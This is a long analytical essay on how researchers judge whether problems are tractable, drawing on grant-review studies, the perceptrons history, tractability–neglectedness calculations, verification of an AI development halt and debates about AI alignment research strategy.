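To repeat parts of a training run, inspectors would need the model and its data, which companies and armies count among their most valuable secrets. Engineers have proposed sealed devices that report only whether the rules have been kept. Such a device would have to resist tampering by a government that has it in its own building for years, and both sides would have to trust its maker.

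A fixed limit on training computation also weakens as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, it would halve six times, and a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once required 6.4 × 10²⁵, more than GPT-4 used. A ban on research is meant to prevent this, but people can think of better methods with little or no computing power. AI systems that do research make such a ban harder to enforce, because the chips running them can look like chips serving customers.

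The difficulty of verifying a halt falls between that of verifying a nuclear test ban and that of verifying a biological weapons ban. A very large training project is hard to hide, like a large nuclear explosion, and governments could probably verify a ban on such projects with existing methods. As the computing needed for a dangerous system shrinks, the problem becomes more like detecting biological weapons work, which may need only a single room. Nobody knows how many chips or weeks a violator would need, so nobody can yet say whether monitoring would meet the American standard of effective verification.

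That uncertainty should make campaigners cautious, but it doesn't show that a halt is unverifiable. Seismologists became much better at detecting nuclear tests once governments paid for the research, and serious work on AI verification has only recently begun. A treaty could also succeed without catching every violation if it slowed the largest projects and made cheating expensive and time-consuming.

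### The political record so far

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to a November report in Reason, Casar now prioritises a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither measure has become law. The Act is close to the unilateral action Alexander criticises, since it would bind American companies whether or not China stopped.

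Diplomacy on AI has moved further than most people would have expected in 2023. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that this appeared in none of the written statements.

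Neither leader has publicly agreed to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. A channel for incidents may make later talks easier. Governments can keep a promise of human control while building ever more capable systems.

Campaigners for a halt face the same deadline as the research they consider too slow. After the 1958 Geneva conference, governments took five years to agree on a nuclear test ban, which still left out underground tests, and the inspectors proposed for biological weapons never started work. Irving expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. A negotiation as long as the test ban's would finish within ten years but not within two, even if it began tomorrow. Campaigners can reply that governments sometimes act much faster in a crisis, and that a pause, unlike a scientific discovery, is something two presidents can order in an afternoon. That is a fair reason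 to try, but the companies and governments involved would still want to know that everyone had obeyed.

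## How well researchers judge which problems can be solved

The verdicts on underground test detection, the magnetic mirror, the fusion reactor, biological inspections, MIRI's engineering programme and the reverse-engineering of neural networks all depended on estimates of what a few more years of work would produce. Few people have measured how good researchers are at making such estimates. The largest body of data comes from panels of scientists who score grant applications.

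### Grant reviewers' scores

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH converts reviewers' scores into percentile ranks, where 0 is the best, and its institutes generally fund applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

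The study tested whether reviewers had noticed anything that wasn't on an applicant's CV. It compared applicants with similar publications, past grants, experience and institutions, whose proposals went to the same panel in the same year. A score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers were best at spotting exceptional work, since the same difference in score was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren took the findings as a sign that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

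Li and Agha found no evidence that reviewers could screen out work that few people would cite, a skill similar to judging that a problem is intractable. However, their study covered only funded grants, and panels rejected 40 to 50% of applications without discussing them. If most of the hopeless projects were in that group, the study would have missed reviewers' success in screening them out.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half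 would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the NIH had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among them at random or by its own priorities. *Research Funding* argues for such a lottery at greater length. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used one for some of its grants.

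The two results are compatible. The average grant in the full sample received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, which is small next to the standard deviation of 574. An average difference of 44 is useful to a funder that makes thousands of awards, but it provides very little help in predicting how one project will do. Leaving out the poor scores also makes any scoring system look less predictive, much as height seems to matter less in basketball if one studies only professionals. Excluding them is reasonable when studying how to rank good applications, but the result doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise bad ones.

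Both analyses also have a more basic limitation, which is that they cover only funded projects, and nobody knows what the rejected ones would have found. The problem is worse when a community judges an agenda intractable, because that judgment usually stops the work that could have proved it wrong.

### Managers who can end a project

People who call a programme intractable have usually seen some results, whereas a grant panel judges a plan. The closest evidence on judgements made after seeing results comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. Its staff can abandon a project early, or change its budget and timetable as results come in, while most public funders award a grant and leave the researchers alone. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes how a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

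*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) draws on the agency's internal records to study how staff used these powers. Staff often revised projects, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had their time or money cut went on to produce fewer early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut.

This suggests that managers could recognise weak projects while the work was under way. Comparing them with projects of the same final size is sensible, because a smaller budget would by itself reduce output. But the cut may also have lowered output in other ways, for example by prompting good staff to leave. The best test of the managers' judgement would be to keep funding a random selection of the projects they wanted to cut and see how many recovered, but nobody did this.

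In a companion study, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney examined how the agency chose projects. Its programme directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Selecting by average score would have excluded many of these. An agency that can stop a project cheaply has less need to be right at the start, so it can take such risks.

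### How far AI safety researchers agree

AI safety has no equivalent of 30 years of grant records, and much of its research concerns systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used the opinions of experienced researchers in place of results. It mainly tested whether AI models could judge research proposals, but it also measured how often the human experts agreed.

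Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question separately. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each could revise the scores. Baig and colleagues checked each person's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion:

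| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so overall the experts' preferences were almost no help in predicting what their colleagues would prefer, before or after discussion. Only the judgements they felt sure of after discussion, 65 of the 353 comparisons, were clearly better than chance.

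For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of the kind experts find easy to judge, and they estimated that other experts would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

Recordings of the discussions showed why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody did not know about earlier work. Other disagreements were about facts that nobody yet knew, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations (23%), and about how to weigh a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty (21%). Better reading would fix the misreadings and the unfamiliarity with earlier work, but it would not settle disagreements about how future AI systems will behave.

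The researchers also had only 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, three for each of five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too few resources to form a considered opinion. That seems right, and a funder or team leader would normally spend much longer. But more time would not necessarily have helped with the disagreements about future AI, which were the most common kind.

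Models did worse than people. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and nearly every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. One reason was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the small differences between models may be due to chance. The near-chance scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are more informative, because both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

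### Agreement with experts is not success

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE to find out which would have worked, so models are scored against researchers' opinions. A model that scored 100% would reproduce those opinions, including any mistakes the researchers shared. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Baig and colleagues acknowledged this. They used human judgement because there is no other way to check answers to the field's hardest questions.

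Other measures of research taste exist, and the results depend heavily on which one is used. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that four research communities went on to publish. The agents fell well short, more because they failed to turn the community's general directions into concrete approaches than because they missed those directions. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind on expected success. Comparing proposals with published papers rewards resemblance to what people pursued, so it would penalise an agent that correctly avoided a fashionable dead end. However, the reviewers gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which counts against the theory that the agents had found good opportunities everyone else had missed.

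In *TasteVal* (2026), which used the outcomes of experiments, AI exceeded a baseline set by human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Together, these tests suggest that models are good at predicting which experiment will produce a better number, and much less good at judging which question is worth asking. But the tests differ in so many ways that this is only a plausible reading. The experts behind the TASTE labels may also have been poor judges, in which case a low score would be weak evidence about the models. Someone could check this by funding a random sample of the proposals and seeing in two years whose preferences had predicted the results.

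### When AI agents can keep trying

Choosing the wrong problem matters less when each attempt takes little effort, and AI agents can try many ideas. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study of whether language models can help with alignment research. The study focused on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

An agent may not need good taste if it can test its ideas. Suppose only one idea in twenty works and the agent chooses blindly. If it tries 50, the chance that at least one works is

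1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A human team that can make only three attempts would have to choose its ideas far better to match that. But the calculation assumes that a test can pick out the idea that worked. If the test is faulty, each of the agent's 50 attempts is another chance to find something that merely looks good.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems with an easily checked numerical result "number-go-up tasks" and wants the field to build more of them. One example is making a model harder to jailbreak. Even so, frmsaul expects people to go on deciding which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

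A team that tried six methods in three years and failed with all of them used to have a reasonable case for calling a programme intractable and stopping. If AI agents can try hundreds of methods in a month, six failures are a small sample, at least for a problem with a reliable test of whether a method works.

### How fast a verdict can date

This can happen quickly, as it has in mathematics. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. Baig and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In November, Hall and Myers wrote that AI was solving extremely complex open problems "at a remarkable clip".

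Mathematicians' long failure to solve such a problem was evidence that it was out of reach. But a judgement based on that failure would soon have been out of date, because the tools changed.

These results may not carry over to a programme such as alignment, because mathematicians can recognise a solution when they see one. A proof may take decades to find and still be quick to check, and a computer can check it line by line if it is written in a formal language. An AI system can therefore make thousands of failed attempts at no cost beyond the computing, and learn from them because the checker reliably identifies which steps were wrong.

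A proposal for keeping a very capable AI under control has no such checker, and a good result on today's models may not hold for later ones. A persuasive wrong answer is also more dangerous than a clumsy one. If researchers choose among thousands of AI-written proposals by how convincing they look, the ones they pick may not be the soundest.

A single research programme can include both problems that a proof or calculation can settle and problems that it can't. MIRI's questions about how an agent can trust its successor include precise mathematical conjectures, which AI might now settle quickly, but a proof checker can't establish whether a theorem about idealised agents is useful to an engineer working on a real system. In fusion research, AI could redo a calculation of radiation losses in minutes, but somebody would still have to build a reactor wall and wait to see how long it lasted.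 In biological arms control, the missing requirement is often a government's consent.

A judgment about whether a programme is tractable is therefore likely to become outdated fastest when the obstacle is a calculation or a proof, and more slowly when the answer depends on a machine, an opponent or a future system that nobody can examine yet. Even the slower judgments are worth revisiting sooner than they would have been a few years ago, because AI may help find a cheaper experiment or a better measurement. Deciding how to act in the meantime means weighing tractability against neglectedness.

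### What it costs to change subject

Researchers also stay with or leave a problem for reasons that have little to do with whether it can be solved. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured one of these reasons in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in the previous three years, and counted less overlap as a larger move away from the author's earlier work.

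About 7% of the papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2% of those that moved furthest from it. The same pattern holds for patents and in nearly every field, and it has grown stronger over the past five decades.

Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay, perhaps because their earlier work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that led researchers into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who moved further still tended to have their new work cited less. This makes it more likely that the move itself harms their work, although citations may also undervalue newcomers who are not yet known in a field.

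The penalty for changing fields gives specialists a good reason to keep working on a doubtful programme. An expert on magnetic mirrors may privately think they are unlikely to work, but still expect to achieve more by staying than by moving to a field where everyone else has a twenty-year head start. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating a field's persistence as a sign of confidence. Established researchers who leave despite the harm to their careers give stronger evidence of what they believe, unless a richer field has offered to pay for the move.

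Funding can make researchers too optimistic or too pessimistic about whether a problem can be solved. Reviewer bias may contribute. One statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH applications, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that it influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions. When a field relies on a few funders, one change of opinion can leave its laboratories without staff. Younger researchers then see nobody hiring and choose another field, and the lack of new results seems to confirm that the subject was a dead end.

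### How neural networks fell out of favour

The best-documented case is the early history of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the weights on its inputs. Newspapers printed extravagant predictions about it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines could not do.

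A small example shows the kind of limit involved. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. It should fire when exactly one input is on. To fire for either input alone, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. To stay silent when both are off, it needs t to be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, which means it also fires when both inputs are on. No choice of weights can prevent this.

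A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third fires when the first is active and the second is not. In 1969, however, nobody had a good general method for training a network with several layers. Minsky and Papert considered extending perceptrons to more layers and reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called for research to confirm or reject it.

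*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran 1996) challenged the usual story that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* had proved neural networks a dead end, so people sensibly stopped working on them. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran drew partly on interviews with people involved. Rosenblatt and other network researchers already knew that single-layer machines had serious limits, and some were trying to train deeper ones. The book's theorems did not settle whether they would succeed. In Olazaran's account, the belief that neural networks in general were a dead end took hold as a rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, was winning funding, students and prestige. Minsky and Papert were leading proponents of that approach.

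In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert acknowledged that there had been some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had thought work on neural networks was wasting money and research effort.

The evidence in 1969 gave researchers some reason to leave neural network research. The early promises had failed, computers were very slow, and a researcher who wanted results within five years would probably have done better with symbolic methods. But researchers were wrong to treat an openly stated intuition about deeper networks as though it were as well established as the theorems about shallow ones, and once most of them had left, few remained to test it.

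Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Others, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, kept working on networks but received much less attention. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers to form useful internal representations, and the field revived. In the same 1988 essay, Papert called the story of powerful new networks seriously exaggerated.

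## Weighing tractability against neglectedness

A scientist who took up neural networks in 1975 would have had few competitors and little encouragement. One more researcher makes a bigger difference in an empty field, but the others may have left for a good reason. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, weigh these two considerations with a formula made of three ratios:

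good done ÷ extra effort = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra effort)

Importance, tractability and neglectedness can be defined as three ratios. Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent solved per percent increase in effort, and neglectedness is the percent increase in effort per unit of effort added. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per unit of effort.

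Suppose completely solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, so solving each percent of it is worth 10. People have already spent 200 researcher-years on it, and 1% more effort would solve another 0.1% of the problem. One extra year is a 0.5% increase in effort, so it is worth 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 units.

Tractability usually means progress per unit of effort, but in the formula it means progress per percentage increase in effort. The usual meaning already includes neglectedness, because it equals the formula's tractability multiplied by its neglectedness. Someone who uses the usual meaning and then adds a bonus for neglectedness counts neglectedness twice.

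As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, the formula is true by definition, so by itself it can't predict how future work will go. For that, people have to assume something about how progress depends on effort. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic. If R is the effort spent so far and k is a constant, then

progress = k × ln R

and one more unit of effort adds about k/R. Every doubling of effort buys the same progress, but a doubling costs 20 researcher-years when R is 20 and 2,000 when R is 2,000.

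In plenty of tasks, early spending doesn't achieve more than later spending. If a yard is full of rubbish, the tenth lorry takes away as much as the first. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody can vaccinate billions of people for that amount. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

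### Problems of unknown difficulty

The case for logarithmic returns to research rests mainly on our ignorance of how hard problems are. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in 2014. In his simplified model, a problem's difficulty is the amount of effort needed to solve it, and any less effort achieves nothing. People can estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop, but they may not know the difficulty of building an economical fusion reactor to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, he counts a problem's difficulty as unknown in this sense if no tenfold range seems more than 30% likely to contain it.

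In such cases he suggests treating the difficulty as log-uniform, meaning that it is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If z units have failed, the difficulty must be greater than z, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is about

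1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

The z at the front is the effort already spent, so the chance falls roughly as 1/R.

Cotton-Barratt offers this as a starting point for people who know very little, and it stops being accurate when they know more. If a project includes a routine stage that takes 1,000 units of effort, it can't succeed with less than that. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, much of the probability of success belongs at that level of effort.

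### Does tractability vary much?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, used logarithmic returns to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people tend to think. His baseline was a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if people double the effort. A problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thought that much effort would give humanity a much better chance than 10% on most solvable problems, including starting a colony on Mars. The tractability of most problems worth considering would then lie within a hundredfold range.

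Importance and neglectedness vary far more than tractability does. Kwa was therefore suspicious of people who agree that one cause is 300 times as large as another but set it aside as 100 times less tractable.

One reader objected that Kwa had assumed the conclusion. This is partly right. Logarithmic returns imply only that a given problem stays equally tractable as effort grows. To compare different problems, Kwa also had to judge what a thousandfold increase would achieve. Another reader thought that attempts to steer human culture over the very long run might vary in tractability by at least six orders of magnitude. Some projects may also do more harm than good, and no range of positive numbers covers those.

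Kwa allowed for exceptions: problems without logarithmic returns, problems that may have no solution, and problems nobody knows how to attack. People who call a research programme intractable usually have one of these in mind, so Kwa's argument doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason to ask which exception they mean and how they know it applies.

### Two agendas compared

Suppose a funder has to choose between two research agendas, and success in either would be worth the same. The funder treats the difficulty of each as log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years. Agenda A has had 20 years of failed effort and agenda B has had 2,000. If both are solvable, the chances that the next researcher-year succeeds are about

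A: 1 ÷ (20 × ln 500) ≈ 0.80%

B: 1 ÷ (2,000 × ln 5) ≈ 0.031%

The next year of work on A is about 26 times as likely to succeed as the next year on B. The difference in past effort alone would make it 100 times as likely, but B's long failure also narrows the total work it might need to between 2,000 and 10,000 years, which raises the chance of success in the next year.

Now suppose the funder thinks A may be impossible, and gave it a 50% chance of being solvable before anyone started. A solvable agenda has a 67% chance of surviving 20 researcher-years unsolved, so the chance that A is solvable becomes

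(0.5 × 0.67) ÷ (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5) ≈ 40%

The next year of work on A has a 0.32% chance of success, still about ten times B's chance even if B is certainly solvable. B would be the better choice only if A's initial chance of being solvable had been below about 5.6%.

Seven people do twenty researcher-years of work in about three years. On these assumptions, the failure of one small team should make an outsider only slightly more pessimistic. Anyone who wants to call the agenda hopeless needs another reason, such as Todd Rider's calculation of how much energy a proton–boron plasma radiates. But if B had also started with a 50% chance of being solvable, 2,000 researcher-years without success would have cut that chance to about 15%.

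The funder can also work out in advance when to stop funding A. If A keeps failing and B is certain to be solvable, B becomes the better choice after about 250 researcher-years in total.

### Deadlines and work in sequence

Suppose the world needs a solution within five years, and the funder can put ten people on either agenda, for a total of 50 researcher-years. A's chance of success by the deadline is about 8%, allowing for the 60% chance that it is impossible, while B's is about 1.5%. A is still ahead, but the deadline has narrowed the gap because A's early years are worth more than its later ones.

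That changes if some of the work has to be done in sequence. Ten engineers can't find out in one year how a reactor wall will look after ten years. If A still needs seven years of sequential steps, it will miss the five-year deadline however many people join. B's researchers may have finished their slow steps long ago. If the funder is sure that B's remaining work fits into five years but unsure about A's, A is the better choice only if its chance of fitting is above about 19%.

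Alignment may be an extreme case. Some in the field worry that each new leading researcher tends to start a separate line of work instead of speeding up an existing one. If every line takes 30 years, recruiting 20 more leaders improves the odds that somebody eventually succeeds, but nobody will succeed within ten years. A halt to AI development appeals to people who believe this because it would give researchers more time, which a larger budget can't do.

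The funder also has to consider what everyone else will do. Suppose others are going to spend 500 more researcher-years on A before the deadline in any case. The funder's extra year then matters only if A's difficulty happens to lie just beyond the total of 520. If A is solvable, the chance of that is

1 ÷ (520 × ln 500) ≈ 0.031%

which is the same as B's chance if nobody else is going to work on B. A's 26-fold advantage has gone. Neglectedness should therefore include the effort people expect in the future. This also makes work on early deadlines more valuable than their probability alone would suggest, since other people will have had less time to contribute.

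### The prior drives the result

All these figures depend on the range of 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, which is invented. Other starting assumptions give very different answers, even if both agendas are certainly solvable:

| Assumption about difficulty | Next year on A | Next year on B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1 to 2,100 | 1.07% | 1.02% | 1.05 |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.031% | 26 |
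| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.46% | 0.0080% | 57 |
| Power law with no upper limit | c ÷ 20 | c ÷ 2,000 | 100 |

In the first row, B has nearly caught up because its researchers must be close to the end. If A also had 1,000 years of unavoidable routine work ahead, its chance of success next year would be zero. In the last row, the constant c describes how quickly very high difficulties become less likely.

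For a real field, people have to take the range from somewhere. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with earlier problems, using rough estimates from AI models:

- Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries.
- The moon landings, including the rocketry that led to them, took about 3.5 million.
- Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 on whether P equals NP, roughly the question of whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. They have not settled it.
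- Alignment has had somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000.

Suppose alignment has received 10,000 person-years of work and its difficulty is log-uniformly distributed up to that of the moon landings. The next doubling of effort then has about a 12% chance of solving it, close to Kwa's baseline. But this estimate leaves out the possibility that a problem, such as P versus NP, requires an idea that only a few people could have. In that case, more money and staff may not bring a solution much closer.

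People who know the field well start from such different assumptions that calculating the value of another researcher-year won't bring them to agree. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would probably be enough and there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Geoffrey Irving's estimate is still about 50%.

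### Choosing a problem with an attack

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, treated tractability as part of importance. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he said that solving time travel, teleportation or antigravity would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on these problems, and he did not consider them important "because we do not have an attack".

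Hamming thought that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems of this kind in mind, and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way into one. This is sensible advice for someone who can wait, but it is less helpful when there is a deadline, because somebody has to look for a way in before anyone has found one. That person would have nothing to show a funder who followed Hamming's rule.

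The biologist Uri Alon, in *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), treats ease and interest as separate scales. He rules out any problem that is both harder and less interesting than another. Among the problems that remain, the right choice depends on the person. A new student needs an early success, while the head of a laboratory can take on something harder. Alon advises newcomers to spend at least three months choosing. He also warns that research rarely goes straight from a question to its answer, though people who get lost may find a better question. A forecast of how tractable the first question is therefore matters less to a scientist who is free to switch to the better one.

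Hamming and Alon were advising individual scientists. If every newcomer to a field sensibly picks a problem that will produce a result within a year, nobody may be working on the problem the field exists to solve.

### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks roughly this has happened. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared most of the field to a drunk who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

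Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even when the sensors people use to check on it may have been tampered with. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. After a few months, Alice correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob has some small results that everyone can see, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results make humanity safer. Over the years, the field fills up with people like Bob.

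Wentworth adds that newcomers who see no way to start on a hard problem flinch, then find reasons to work on an easier one. AI companies have a similar incentive, since an executive who wants to race will prefer a theory of safety that permits racing. Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

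One later reviewer replied that much of this "streetlighting" is correct prioritisation by tractability, and that Wentworth was mostly complaining that other people had different taste. Another reader objected to the story about Alice, since no theorem rules out a solution to her problem and people often give up at the first apparent hurdle. This objection seems right, because if 20 researcher-years of failure are weak evidence about whether a problem is solvable, a few months are almost no evidence. Alice may have good reason to think that she is the wrong person for the problem, but that doesn't mean the problem is intractable.

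In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who defended ambitious interpretability, argued that most work in any field is poor and a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that this had been true of AI itself, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as seemed likely, so on interpretability, at least, they disagreed more about how much time was left than about the research.

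Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob is plausible because it doesn't require anybody to behave badly. But as Wentworth says, the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so the account isn't evidence that Bob is wasting his time. It does suggest that judging projects by proxy tasks, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team now does, is risky, because Bob will usually pass and Alice will usually fail. Funding people for years without results is also risky. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a publishable theory, but most people funded for that long without results won't produce anything comparable.

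*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* gives another reason to avoid the most obvious problems. If company leaders and governments can see that a safety problem is unsolved, they are unlikely to allow a system's release until somebody solves it. Solving it therefore brings the release forward, while problems they don't understand remain. The argument fails if commercial pressure leads them to allow the release anyway, and work on the obvious problems is then worth much more.

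### What a small number of researchers can mean

McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A summary on the website Mentat puts Olson's count at about 373 people at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their staff.

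These numbers depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. McAleese lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, but according to Mentat, Olson's figure for the company is about 200. Readers also told McAleese that his numbers for some organisations looked too low.

The differences within the field are larger. The active organisations that McAleese lists under agent foundations have 8 full-time researchers between them, while those under interpretability have about 120. He gives each organisation only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability, but a gap would remain even after a large correction. By the formula, the small number of researchers makes agent foundations look like a good area to work in. But the area might be small because capable people examined it and found nothing useful to do. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually decided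 that they could find no useful work that would produce results in time.

In the comparison of A and B, the funder started with a 50% chance that A was solvable and would have preferred B only if that chance fell below 5.6%. For neglect alone to lower it that far, a hopeless agenda would have to be about 17 times as likely to end up neglected as a solvable one. Researchers probably don't judge agendas well enough to produce so large a difference, given that experienced AI safety researchers could barely predict which proposals their colleagues would prefer.

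Researchers who avoid a field may not have judged it independently. A researcher whom MIRI once supported wrote in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If so, the empty field mostly reflects MIRI's opinion, and a funder who treats the two as separate evidence counts that opinion twice.

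A field can also look more neglected than it is. People like Alice leave without publishing anything, and MIRI kept most of its engineering work secret. If A has had 180 researcher-years of unrecorded failure on top of its official 20, its advantage over B falls from 26 times to about 4. Researchers considering a field that looks empty would therefore benefit from finding the people who left and asking what they tried. Some may have left, as Garriga-Alonso did, because they thought others would finish the job.

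### Why a field may need disagreement

A funder placing one more researcher can pick the better agenda, but if a whole field does the same, everyone may end up on one approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

Suppose ten scientists are looking for the structure of a molecule. If all of them use the better method, they have a 60% chance of finding it. Seven would have a 57% chance, because the last few add little. The other three, using a less promising method, would have a 24% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the divided group's chance is

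1 − 0.43 × 0.76 ≈ 67%

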